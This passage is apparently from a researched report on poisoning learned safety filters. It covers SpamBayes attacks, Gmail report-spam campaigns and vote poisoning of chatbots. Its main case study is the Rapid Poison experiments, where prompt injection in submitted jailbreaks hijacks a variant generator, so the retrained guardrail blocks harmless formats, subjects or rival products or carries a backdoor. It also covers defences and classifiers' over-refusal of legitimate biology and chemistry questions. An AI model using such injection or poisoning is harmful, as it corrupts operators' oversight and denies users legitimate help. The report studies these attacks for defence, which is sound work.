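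The researchers devised the dictionary attack for the first purpose. It sends messages stuffed with ordinary words. SpamBayes scores each word separately, so adding a word to a planted message doesn't weaken the message's effect on the other words' scores. The ideal attack message would therefore contain every word the victim might receive. The researchers approximated it with an English dictionary of 98,568 words and, in another version, the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings.

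The main test used training sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. With 101 planted messages, a rate of about 1%, the Usenet version of the attack made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. A simulated version with every possible word soon made the filter label all legitimate mail as spam.

Each planted message contained a whole dictionary, so the 1% figure understates the attack's size. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the Usenet messages contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, which means the attacker had supplied about 86% of the words in the training set. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) suggested limiting the number of words the filter learns from any one message. Mason also pointed out that a similar attack had been public since 2004 and that spammers didn't seem to have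 used it.

A word limit would do little against the other attack, which Nelson and colleagues call the focused attack. The attacker needs only the words likely to appear in one expected message. If that message is a rival's bid, the words might include the names of the rival company, its products and its employees. Bids may also follow a common template, which makes the words easier to guess.

The researchers tested this on 20 legitimate target messages, using an inbox of 5,000. They planted 300 messages, 6% of the inbox, and simulated an attacker who guessed each word of the target with a fixed probability. With 30% of the words guessed, the filter changed its verdict on 60% of the targets. With 100 planted messages and half the words guessed, it misclassified 32%. Twenty targets are too few for precise rates, but the attacker clearly doesn't need to know the whole message. Guessed words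 become much more suspicious, while the others become only slightly less so. In the council's inbox, if the attacker failed to guess a word with the same history as "tender", its score would fall from 0.109 to 0.107 after 20 planted messages.

A successful focused attack may also go unnoticed, because the council receives one fewer bid and Halvorsen may assume another firm won the contract.

### Testing a message before learning from it

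Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. The first, Reject On Negative Impact, measures how a message affects the filter before adding it to the training set. It draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages from the existing mail, trains one filter with the new message and one without it, and compares their errors. It repeats this five times with different samples and rejects the message if it does enough harm on average.

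This method caught every dictionary message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test. Each dictionary message reduced the number of correctly recognised legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a simple cut-off between those numbers could separate the two. The small training samples help because one bad message among 21 has a far larger effect than one among 10,000.

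The defence couldn't tell focused attack messages from ordinary spam. A message aimed at a future bid does little harm to the filter's accuracy on the 50 test messages unless some of them resemble that bid. CaseLaw's validation posts can miss attacks on rare subjects in much the same way. A variant of the defence checks the effect on a chosen target instead of on general accuracy, but *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out that the defender then has to know the attacker's target. A council that expects bids could make a reasonable guess and test with last year's bids. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) warns that both versions can miss entries that do little harm individually but cause errors together.

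The test messages also have to be trustworthy, or an attacker can corrupt the test. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) notes that a clean set may be expensive or impossible to collect, and that a defender who can collect a large one could train on that alone.

Computing time is a bigger obstacle for modern guardrails. The number of filters to train grows in proportion to the number of new entries. This is tolerable for SpamBayes, since training it means little more than updating word counts, but a neural network has to be retrained each time. If one run takes three hours, testing 10,000 samples with just one extra run each would take 30,000 hours, or more than three years on a single machine. The method was comparatively slow even with simple models that predict numbers, taking an average of 14.80 seconds on a health care dataset in *Manipulating Machine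 Learning* (2018), compared with 0.02 seconds for the paper's own defence. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) also criticises it as sample-inefficient, meaning that it takes many training runs to estimate an entry's effect reliably. An operator could test entries in batches or use a smaller model, but a bad result for a batch wouldn't show which entry caused it, and an entry might not affect a small model as it does the real one.

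The second defence adjusts the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam may still score higher than legitimate mail even if both score above 0.9. Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on half the mail, scored the other half and used the results to choose new thresholds. For each possible threshold, they counted the spam that scored below it and the legitimate mail that scored above it. They set the lower threshold where spam made up 5% or 10% of that total, and the upper one where it made up 95% or 90%.

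With these thresholds, the filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam during a dictionary attack, though it marked a moderate amount as unsure. It also marked almost all the spam as unsure, even at a poisoning rate of 1%. The user would have to sort that mail by hand, so the spammer would still have succeeded. The researchers didn't test this defence against focused attacks, but it would probably fail there too, because a focused attack raises the score of one message while leaving most others unchanged, which places the target among the spam.

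### When users supply the labels

Large webmail providers let users label mail, which removes the limit that kept SpamBayes' attackers from creating a blind spot. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explain in *The War Against Spam* that Gmail's sender ratings and learned rules relied heavily on people clicking "Report Spam", which many users seldom or never did. If fewer than half the recipients reported a new kind of spam, the unreported copies could enter the training set as legitimate mail, so Google's engineers had to choose their samples carefully. Users corrected legitimate mail marked as spam even less often, because many hardly ever looked in their spam folder. Fewer people see over-blocking, so it can last longer than a blind spot of the same size.

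*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) describes bots that took over webmail accounts and used them to vote "not spam" on incoming spam, which let the spammers keep sending from the same internet addresses for longer. Using four months of voting data from a large provider, the researchers detected 1.1 million accounts that may have been compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

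Google has reported similar campaigns against Gmail. Bursztein (2018) writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts to skew its classifier between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This is good evidence that attackers try the method, but it only weakly supports the claim that the method works, because Bursztein doesn't say how much spam got through as a result.

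Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to further reports from the same user. How well such a limit works depends on the price of an account. Hearn (2012), in *Abuse at scale*, recalls that after Gmail opened registration to everyone, teams of people solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out bots, for a dollar per thousand. If each account needed one CAPTCHA and could submit ten reports, an attacker could submit 10,000 reports for a dollar in CAPTCHA fees. Providers have other checks, but a cap on its own mostly leads attackers to get more accounts.

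Bursztein also recommends running the new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic to see how much has changed. Before it goes live, the new classifier should also have to pass a test on a "golden dataset", a curated collection of attacks and normal content. The golden dataset test resembles the rejection test for SpamBayes but checks a whole round of training at once, which makes it practical for a large model. It can stop a bad update, but someone still has to find the entries responsible, and like the rejection test, it is weak against narrow attacks.

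People also use reports to get legitimate content removed. Bursztein describes a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor, and *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) cites research on targeted reporting campaigns against sex workers and LGBTQ+ creators. Such a campaign can work without changing a classifier if the platform removes posts after enough complaints. If the platform later trains on those removals, it may also remove similar posts by people nobody reported. Bursztein advises against linking reports directly to penalties and recommends first checking whether the reports are authentic.

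Systems that collect opinions from many people can also be manipulated. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) examines the system that the social network X uses to publish corrections written and rated by its users. When about 20% of raters worked together to reject helpful notes with a particular slant, the algorithm suppressed all of those notes. That is far more than the 1% that crippled SpamBayes, and the attack causes a visible drop in the number of notes published with that slant. A moderation team could check for a similar drop by tracking how much content its filter approves on each topic.

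### Votes on a chatbot's answers

Chatbot companies collect votes too, and some use them for training. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied an attacker who could write prompts and vote on the answers but couldn't write the answers. This is nearly the reverse of the SpamBayes attack, in which the attacker wrote the text but couldn't choose the label. Being unable to write the answers turned out to be a weak limit, because a prompt can lead a model to state a falsehood some of the time, and the attacker can then upvote those answers.

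Hillel and colleagues trained small language models on 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them poisoned. On multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the share of false answers rose from 5% to as much as 65%. On false financial news it rose from 34% to 80.7%, and it was still 73% when they mixed only 100 poisoned answers with 10,000 ordinary ones. The absolute number of poisoned answers mattered more than the poisoning rate. They suggest that the planted answers all push the model in one direction, while unrelated feedback does little to counter them. In SpamBayes, by contrast, extra ordinary mail weakens the attack if it contains the affected word. With ten times as much ordinary mail of the same kind, 20 planted messages would raise the score of "tender" to only 0.17, instead of 0.52.

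The attack was much less effective when the models had to answer in their own words. At the usual doses, they reverted to what they had known before about both the invented animal and the financial news. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of the 10,000 answers were poisoned, they gave the false answer only 16% of the time. The models learned insecure programming more easily, producing the vulnerable code in 60% of open-ended tasks. The researchers think it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to replace what it knows. If so, making a safety-trained model refuse more often should be among the easier changes, though they didn't test this.

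Honest votes can skew a model as well. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users often skipped the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and gave it later for the final answer. They also tended to vote at the end of a conversation, when flattery was common. A model trained to predict these votes therefore favoured long answers over useful questions and rewarded flattery. The developers used the predicted votes only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers and did not train the chatbot directly on them.

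## Rapid Response: a classifier retrained on the jailbreaks it missed

Chatbot companies can also improve their guardrails using the jailbreaks that get past them. They ask a generator model to write many jailbreaks similar to one that worked, then retrain the classifier on the results. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed this because attackers kept breaking new defences, some within hours of release. Nobody had built a filter that never failed, so the paper aimed for one that its owner could repair quickly.

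SpamBayes also learned from its attackers' messages, but each message entered its training set once. In Rapid Response, the generator model produces many new examples from each one it receives, and *Rapid Poison* tests what happens when an attacker exploits this.

### From one jailbreak to a thousand

The classifier checks each prompt before the chatbot sees it. Peng and colleagues assume that it will miss some jailbreaks but that a slower check, by a person or another model, can later find the harmful answers. Each prompt that produced one then goes to the generator model, which summarises how the trick works and writes new prompts that use it for other harmful purposes. The researchers generated 1,000 variants for each type of jailbreak. They then retrained Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, on a mix of these variants and harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT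 conversations.

The researchers tested this on six types of jailbreak. After the classifier had learned from one example of each, the success rate of further attacks of the same types fell by a factor of more than 240. For modified versions that it hadn't seen, the rate fell by a factor of more than 15. When they trained the classifier on repeated copies of the original examples, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of variants.

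Rapid Response also tested alternatives to retraining, including a lookup guardrail that put the five most similar stored jailbreaks into a language model's prompt. Retraining stopped more attacks than the lookup guardrail and caused fewer extra refusals. An operator therefore has a good reason to choose retraining, even though a bad entry is much easier to remove from a lookup bank than from a retrained classifier.

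Peng and colleagues also warned that attackers who knew how the system adapted might find ways to exploit it.

### How Anthropic uses the method

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) cites Rapid Response and describes a test of it. The report concerns the classifiers that stop Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological and similar weapons. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from earlier tests in which outsiders had tried to beat its classifiers, and split them by date. Training on variants of the earlier half reduced the success rate of the attacks in the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Making a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, although deploying it could take days.

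The new classifier also blocked more harmless content. On a set of graduate-level biology questions, the false positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Nothing suggests that anyone had poisoned the data. Anthropic attributes the increase to the classifier becoming more likely to flag biology content in general, and expects that more harmless biology samples would help.

*Rapid Poison* describes the method as part of Anthropic's production systems. Anthropic says only that it "can use" generated variants, and it lists adjusting the classifiers as one of several possible responses to a new jailbreak. So the company has tested the method and has it available, but it hasn't published how often it trains its deployed classifiers on such variants.

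According to its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic collects jailbreaks from approved participants in a reward programme run through HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement and get free access to a version of the model that lets Anthropic "monitor and train on" their attempts. They try to get answers to eight harmful biology questions, and an automated check assesses whether the answers are informative. On average, more than 100 people a month have taken part since May 2025. In summer 2026, Anthropic opened a second HackerOne programme for jailbreaks involving cyberattacks.

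These people have limited write access. They choose the text of a possible training sample, but Anthropic knows which account submitted it. They also have a financial reason not to poison the classifier, because a new jailbreak that works on all the questions can earn up to $45,000. Someone who used such a jailbreak for poisoning would risk the reward and reveal a working jailbreak to Anthropic.

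Anthropic also pays outside firms to search forums and black markets for jailbreaks. The company doesn't say whether it trains on what they find, but if it does, an anonymous person could get a sample into the training data by posting it where those firms search. Anthropic has reduced its use of another possible source, monitoring past conversations, because it didn't find the results useful enough to act on.

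### An attack through the generator model

*Rapid Poison* reports experiments on a copy of this pipeline. The classifier was Llama Guard 4, a newer Meta model with 12 billion parameters, and versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 generated the jailbreak variants. The researchers chose Gemini because its safety filters are adjustable and because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to write the variants. The training set contained 3,000 generated jailbreaks and 3,000 harmless chats from WildChat.

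The attacker in these experiments could alter only some of the submitted jailbreaks and none of the harmless chats. Everything the generator wrote from a submission was labeled "unsafe". Each submission also had to remain a real jailbreak, or the pipeline would not have collected it.

Correctly labelled jailbreaks would normally just improve the classifier, so the attack uses prompt injection. A poisoned submission contains instructions that make the generator model write harmless text of the attacker's choosing instead of new jailbreaks. The pipeline labels that text unsafe, and the classifier learns to block similar requests from ordinary users.

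Checking the submissions doesn't reveal the poisoning, because they are harmful. The researchers used a language model to judge them, and it classified 97% of the poisoned submissions as harmful, compared with 90% of the ordinary ones. It also judged that 88% of the poisoned submissions still served their original harmful goal, compared with 89% of the ordinary ones. The false label only appears a step later, on text that the attacker never submitted.

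The mislabelled samples in *Rapid Poison* can be harmless questions about contract law. The SpamBayes attackers had less freedom, because their messages really were spam.

### How 18 submissions become 1% of the training set

The researchers started with 300 examples of each of three types of jailbreak. For each type, the generator wrote 1,000 variants, so the average number of training samples per submission was

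α = 1,000 / 300 ≈ 3.33.

More precisely, the pipeline used 200 of the submissions three times and 100 of them four times. If an attacker wants a share p of a training set with N samples, the number of poisoned submissions needed is

r = pN / α.

Reaching 1% of the 6,000 training samples takes 18 submissions (60 / 3.33). These produce 54 to 72 samples, or 0.9% to 1.2% of the training set, depending on how many of them the pipeline uses four times.

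These figures assume that the generator always follows the attacker's instructions. If it does so in only 70% of cases, the expected number of bad samples falls from 60 to 42, and the poisoning rate to 0.7%. The rates in *Rapid Poison* are therefore upper limits, and the attacks worked with somewhat less poisoned data than the headline rate.

The attacker's 18 submissions are 2% of all 900 jailbreaks in the experiment and 6% of the 300 of the type the attacker could alter. In a reward programme with 100 active participants, 18 could be a lot for one person to submit, depending on how many attempts each participant makes. If the programme accepted only three training examples per participant, along the lines Bursztein recommends for spam reports, the attacker would need six approved accounts to submit all 18.

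The paper's closing statement claims that a single crafted input grows into "hundreds" of poisoned samples, which doesn't fit its own average amplification of 3.33. The claim would make sense for the original version of Rapid Response, where one observed jailbreak could be the only source for 1,000 variants, or almost 17% of a training set of 6,000.

The amplification therefore depends on how rare the submitted type of jailbreak is. An attacker who submits the first example of a new type could get a thousand samples from it, but would get only about three per submission when adding to 300 similar ones. An operator can't simply ignore rare submissions, because the main purpose of Rapid Response is to learn quickly from the first example.

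### What the poisoned classifier blocked

The attacks worked best when they targeted the format of a prompt. The researchers took questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, and wrote them as plain text, as multiple-choice questions or in one of three common software formats. They poisoned 1% of the training set to target one format at a time. They also tested the classifier on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that the attacker hadn't used, to see whether it had learned the format or just the questions.

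| Targeted format | False positive rate, MMLU | False positive rate, GPQA | Highest rate for any other format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 90.5% | 85.3% | 4.0% |
| Multiple choice | 100% | 100% | 29.5% |
| JSON | 100% | 98.2% | 11.6% |
| HTML | 100% | 100% | 1.8% |
| YAML | 100% | 100% | 0.3% |

Without poisoning, the classifier blocked almost none of these questions. The high rates on GPQA mean it had learned to treat the format itself as a sign of a jailbreak. An operator would probably notice quickly if a guardrail blocked all JSON, because many programs use it to send requests to language models. The operator of a general service might take longer to notice a block on multiple-choice questions, but the block would make the chatbot useless to a teacher preparing a multiple-choice exam.

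Attacks that targeted a subject had less consistent results. With 1% poisoning, the false positive rate was 98% for professional law, 96% for econometrics, 75% for international law, 73% for machine learning and 47% for high school biology. The average was 77.8% for the targeted subjects and 4.7% for other subjects. The attack on econometrics also blocked many questions in related subjects such as machine learning, while the one on professional law mostly affected its own subject.

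The average false positive rate of 4.7% outside the target comes from exam questions. An operator would easily notice that rate across a whole service, but might see a much smaller change when watching only everyday conversations. In the attacks on named products, the classifier blocked fewer than 1% of the WildChat conversations used for comparison.

Those attacks made the classifier reject questions that mentioned a particular AI product, which a company could use against a competitor. The classifier blocked almost all questions about the target in every version of the experiment, but the share of questions about rival products that it also blocked varies between charts. In one chart, an attack on ChatGPT blocks 95% of questions about ChatGPT and fewer than 12% of those about Claude or Gemini. In another, the figures are 98% for ChatGPT and about 19% for Claude. In a third, an attack on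 Gemini blocks 98% of questions about Gemini, 47% of those about Claude and 56% of those about ChatGPT.

The paper attributes the wider damage in the third chart to a training setting, the number of samples the classifier processes before each adjustment. It doesn't explain the smaller difference between the first two charts. There is therefore strong evidence that an attacker can block a named product, but much weaker evidence that the attacker can avoid blocking similar products too. The attacker wouldn't control the operator's training settings and might not know them.

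When the researchers poisoned the submissions without prompt injection, the classifier blocked only 6% to 9.5% of questions about the target, so most of the effect came from taking control of the generator. The remaining effect still matters because it didn't depend on hidden instructions. If many genuine jailbreaks happened to mention the same product, the classifier might learn a weak version of the same bias even if nobody had poisoned the submissions.

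The results for general conversation are also hard to reconcile. The paper's introduction gives a false positive rate of up to 88% with 1% poisoning, while the caption of the relevant chart gives 39% to 50% with 5% poisoning. More poisoning should not do less damage, so the figures probably come from different versions of the attack or different tests. Either rate would be disastrous for a chatbot; without poisoning, the retrained classifier blocked 0.8% to 3.2% of the same conversations. In a separate attack on programming tasks, the classifier blocked every task in a collection of real software problems but no ordinary WildChat conversations.

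*Rapid Poison* also reports a backdoor, a hidden weakness triggered by a chosen feature of the input. It caused the classifier to miss up to 96% of harmful queries, even though the attacker could add only samples labelled unsafe.

### Why so few samples are enough

A classifier learns whichever features best separate the two groups of training samples. If 60 of the unsafe samples are multiple-choice questions and hardly any of the safe ones are, the classifier can label those 60 correctly from their format, without learning anything about their content. The building firm's name in the SpamBayes example was vulnerable for the same reason.

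This suggests that the defender could remedy the problem by adding harmless samples with the affected feature, as Anthropic also proposed for the biology questions. If the defender knows that the classifier has started blocking multiple-choice questions, adding a few hundred harmless ones should weaken the shortcut, although *Rapid Poison* doesn't test this.

More harmless samples of the usual kind may not help as much. The attack on general conversation used prompts from WildChat, and it succeeded even though the training set contained 3,000 harmless WildChat prompts. The researchers conclude that harmless data might have to outnumber the poison by orders of magnitude, which would slow retraining. In their main experiment, though, the harmless chats already outnumbered the poisoned samples by 50 to one, so it is unclear how much more would be enough.

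### From over-blocking to a looser filter

An attacker might want a guardrail to block harmless requests because the operator may respond by weakening it. *Rapid Poison* gives this as one of two motives for its attacks, but its experiments don't measure whether operators respond this way.

Suppose an operator tests a classifier on 10,000 harmless chats and accepts a false positive rate of 1%. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier blocks 100 of them. After a poisoned update, another 400 harmless chats score above 0.5. To get back to 100 false positives, the operator has to raise the threshold, perhaps to 0.9. Every jailbreak that scores between 0.5 and 0.9 now gets through, even though the poisoned samples didn't train the classifier to label those jailbreaks safe.

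Rapid Response can make this adjustment without anyone deciding to loosen the filter. After retraining, Peng and colleagues reset the threshold to keep the refusal rate the same. This is sensible with clean data, because otherwise the classifier could block more attacks just by refusing more of everything. But if poisoned examples made the classifier over-block broadly, resetting the threshold would let more jailbreaks through.

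A narrow attack, by contrast, would hardly move the threshold. If only one of the 10,000 test chats mentions a certain company, blocking every question about that company raises the number of blocked chats from 100 to 101, and the company's name stays blocked. Keeping the overall refusal rate constant therefore does little to protect a small group of users, and it can weaken the filter for everyone when the attack is broad.

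Operators take over-blocking seriously. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier guardrail's practical use was limited by a refusal rate of only 0.38% on real traffic and a 23% increase in computing. A poisoned classifier that blocks 40% of ordinary conversations would be unusable, so the operator would have to act within hours.

Researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say whether it used generated variants, but it followed the sequence Rapid Response was designed for, retraining a classifier after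 a bypass was reported.

Anthropic also had to narrow a filter that it had deliberately made too broad. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so users who asked about lab results or symptoms got answers from a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a change in August that reduced switches to the less capable model by about 85%. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, produced new training data and checked that the retrained version still generally caught harmful and ambiguous requests. This is much safer than raising a threshold, but an operator whose service has just stopped answering questions about law may not have several weeks.

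As a quicker option, Anthropic can adjust what it calls a safety margin, a range of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. A smaller margin reduces complaints but makes the classifiers more likely to miss something harmful. If poisoning were the real cause of the complaints, shrinking the margin would leave the bad samples in the training set.

An operator could also go back to the previous classifier. This would end the over-blocking immediately but let through the jailbreaks the update had blocked, including any that honest researchers had reported in the same batch. An attacker who knew about one of those jailbreaks would benefit from the reversal.

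With retraining times as short as Anthropic's, the operator has a better choice. If the batch came from 20 people, staff could train 20 classifiers, each without one person's submissions, and see which classifiers stopped over-blocking. At 30 to 40 minutes each, this would take 10 to 13 hours on one system, plus evaluation time. It wouldn't work as well if the attacker had spread the submissions across several accounts, because removing any one account's submissions might not noticeably change the result.

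### The search for a confirmed attack

No source on Rapid Response describes a confirmed attack of this kind on a deployed guardrail. *Rapid Poison* reports only experiments, and Anthropic's accounts of its classifiers contain no case of poisoning through submitted jailbreaks. The researchers notified the organisations they thought could be affected and received approval to publish. One researcher works at Anthropic and another at Google DeepMind, so at least two large developers could learn of the findings directly.

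The closest confirmed cases are attacks on other kinds of filters, such as the campaigns to make Gmail learn spam as legitimate mail. Given these cases, someone would likely try this on a chatbot's guardrail if the reward were large enough. But the cases don't show that the attack would work against a company that vets its contributors and tests each update.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there haven't been any, because people can't tell from a refusal what caused it. For example, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined some of Fable 5's classifiers to respond to new threats. That was probably an accurate account of an ordinary problem, but a poisoned update would look much the same to anyone outside the company.

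The rise in refusals after the Amazon finding isn't good evidence of poisoning either, because the classifier had just learned to block a technique that resembled normal security work.

### Screening submissions and protecting the generator

*Rapid Poison* tested two defences. In the first, another language model inspected each submission for instructions aimed at the generator. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. The miss rate was higher for the attacks on multiple-choice questions (18.5%) and programming tasks (24.1%).

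Screening makes the attack considerably harder. If about one poisoned submission in ten gets through, an attacker who needs 18 to get through has to send about 175. The attack on programming tasks would take about 75. Dozens of rejected submissions from the same few accounts should also attract attention. If the attacker sent only the original 18, about two would get through and produce six or seven training samples. The researchers didn't retrain a classifier on what remained after screening, so the damage those few samples would do is unknown.

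Removing the injected instructions while keeping the jailbreak proved difficult. In 35% of correct detections, the cleaning step deleted the whole submission, and in 56% it left traces of the injected text. Discarding every flagged submission is safer, but unless someone rewrites the useful part by hand, the classifier learns nothing from a jailbreak that may still work.

The second defence replaced the generator with Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection. It did not follow the attacker's instructions, and the false positive rate for professional law fell from 98% to zero. The test covered only one attack on one subject.

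The researchers warn against relying on it. They wrote their injections by hand and didn't adapt them to the defences, whereas a real attacker could keep trying new versions. They cite work that broke several defences against prompt injection, including SecAlign, and they believe automated attacks will be able to take over any generator. The cited work makes this a reasonable concern, but their experiments don't test it. An attacker outside the company would also have trouble running such an attack, because each attempt might require a new submission and the only sign of success would be a change in the classifier after its next update.

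The most obvious missing test is a filter on the generator's output. The poisoned samples in the over-blocking attacks were ordinary questions, so a second model that checked whether each one was really a jailbreak should have found many of them. *Rapid Poison* mentions such filtering but doesn't measure it. The researchers worry that a strict filter would also remove unusual jailbreaks, which the classifier most needs to learn. By their own figures, the model that judged the submissions failed to recognise 10% of ordinary jailbreaks as harmful, so a similar check on the generated samples might remove roughly that share of the useful ones. Losing 300 of 3,000 variants seems a small loss if it keeps harmless questions out.

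Testing the finished classifier, as Bursztein recommends for spam filters, would also help. The attacks in *Rapid Poison* were so effective against their targets that 20 harmless questions on each subject would have revealed them. A jump from 0 to 19 blocked out of 20 law questions, for example, would be obvious without statistics. Anthropic's evaluation detected a much smaller change, the increase of 3.6 percentage points on biology questions. But a small company that appears in none of the tests would remain vulnerable, as rare subjects did in CaseLaw's validation set.

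### Speed, generality and resistance to poisoning

*Rapid Poison* ends with the much broader claim that a rapid response system can't simultaneously adapt quickly, generalise well enough to remain useful and resist manipulation of its training data. The researchers call this a three-sided dilemma. They offer no proof of it, and one of their own results is evidence against it.

Replacing the generator with SecAlign stopped the attack on law without adding a step to the pipeline. The researchers didn't report how well the resulting classifier caught new jailbreaks, so it may catch fewer of them. They suspect that a specialised generator would write worse variants than the best general models. However, Peng and colleagues got their original results with an ordinary Llama model of the same size. The strongest generator they tried reduced the success rate of attacks by about 40% compared with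 the weakest, though the improvement wasn't steady. Having 1,000 variants in the first place helped much more than using a stronger generator.

A rapid response also leaves more time for checks than the claim implies. Retraining takes Anthropic less than an hour, but the company says its quick responses often take one to ten days. At one minute each, reading all 900 submissions in the *Rapid Poison* experiment would take 15 hours, or about a day for two people. They would miss some cleverly disguised instructions, but they could combine their review with automatic screening and a check on the generated samples. These checks would not guarantee safety against an attacker who adapts, and in that sense the researchers are right that the problem remains open. But the checks could make a system much harder to poison than the one the researchers attacked, while keeping it fast and useful.

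The conflict is sharpest when a new type of jailbreak is spreading and the operator has only one or two examples. Waiting for more would delay the fix, while generating 1,000 variants from a single submission would let a stranger control a sixth of a 6,000-sample training set. The operator could start with 50 variants, limiting that submission to about 0.8% of the set, and generate more after people had checked it or other contributors had sent similar examples. The first version of the new classifier would probably miss more attacks than one trained on all 1,000.

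## Constitutional Classifiers: guardrails trained on generated or supplied examples

Rapid Response can generate examples only after a jailbreak has succeeded. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from written rules, which a generator model turns into training examples before anyone has attacked the system. This doesn't require submissions from strangers, so it avoids the route that *Rapid Poison* exploited. But the guardrail depends on what the rules cover, what the generator model writes and who supplied any outside data.

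### From rules to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version and calls its rules a constitution. The published constitution for chemical weapons lists harmful and harmless subjects. The harmful list includes producing tightly controlled chemicals and turning them into weapons. The harmless list is much longer and includes common medicines, the chemistry of fireworks and laboratory safety. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier is only supposed to catch content about chemical weapons.

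Some of the harmless entries, such as "Developing release systems for a computer program" and "Scaling up production of agriculture", echo the wording of harmful entries about weapons, presumably to stop the classifier from treating words like "release" and "production" as signs of danger. *Rapid Poison* exploited this kind of shortcut to make a classifier block every multiple-choice question.

The generator is a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. It writes requests for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another language model removes any refusals. The developers then create more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and applying known jailbreak techniques to them. They also add harmless requests and answers that they collected from outside contractors rather than Claude's users.

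Finally, they train two classifiers on this data. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the chatbot's answer as it appears. After every token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops.

The generator produces many examples from each rule in the constitution, and their labels depend on which half of the constitution the rule is in. Anyone who can edit the constitution therefore has unusual power over the training data. Putting one subject in the wrong half produces many mislabeled examples, whereas a moderator who mislabels a case in CaseLaw creates only one bad entry.

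### What the refusal figures show

Anthropic's published refusal rates fell from almost half of all traffic to one request in 2,000.

| System | Subject of the rules | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 44% |
| Improved version | The same | About 1.74% |
| Improved version with narrower rules | Chemical weapons | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
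| Previous generation, as measured for the successor's paper | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 0.073% |
| Successor, December 2025 | The same | 0.05% |

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the successor's 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38%. This overstates the gain, because the previous-generation system refused only 0.073% in the paper's own comparison. The successor's rate is about a third lower than that. The 0.38% also represents only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

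The successor mainly changed the system's design, so its figures are weak evidence about the choice of examples. It reads each answer together with the prompt, and a lightweight first check passes only about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. An intermediate version had an even lower refusal rate, 0.036%, but cost about eight times as much to run.

The drop from 44% to 1.74% is also hard to interpret, because Sharma and colleagues changed the thresholds, the underlying model and the amount of training data as well as expanding the harmless rules. To isolate the effect of the harmless rules, they separately trained classifiers with and without the examples generated from those rules, keeping the contractors' harmless data in both cases. Including the generated examples improved robustness against jailbreaks by more than 40%.

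Harmless examples help a classifier catch harmful requests, probably because they reduce over-blocking. When a classifier over-blocks, the operator has to raise the threshold, as after a poisoned Rapid Response update, and more jailbreaks then get through. Removing any one of three groups of examples (harmless chemistry, crimes unrelated to chemistry and everyday subjects) also made the classifiers worse.

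People who ask about chemistry are refused more often than the overall refusal rate suggests. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, the chatbot refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers' share is about nine times the increase they caused on general traffic, although the chemistry conversations came from a different service. On chemistry exam questions, the false positive rate was 1.5% for the MMLU collection and 26% for the much harder GPQA. Larger classifiers generally did better at the same level of robustness, so Sharma and colleagues attribute the false positives more to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry than to the method.

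Claude Fable 5's safeguards also triggered far more often in one subject than on average. When the model launched in June 2026, Anthropic reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, even though they blocked almost all biology questions. For the August update, Anthropic first rewrote the constitution's rules to exempt specific harmless uses and asked experts for feedback on the changes. The update cut biology-related switches to a less capable model by about 85%. That figure counts all such switches, so it can't be used to work out how many had been mistakes. The classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, which have both medical and military uses.

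To discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, but only in the categories where it says its false positive rates are lowest. By September, biology was one of these categories. Users whose requests are wrongly blocked in these categories can therefore be charged without getting an answer.

### How a generator can skew the examples

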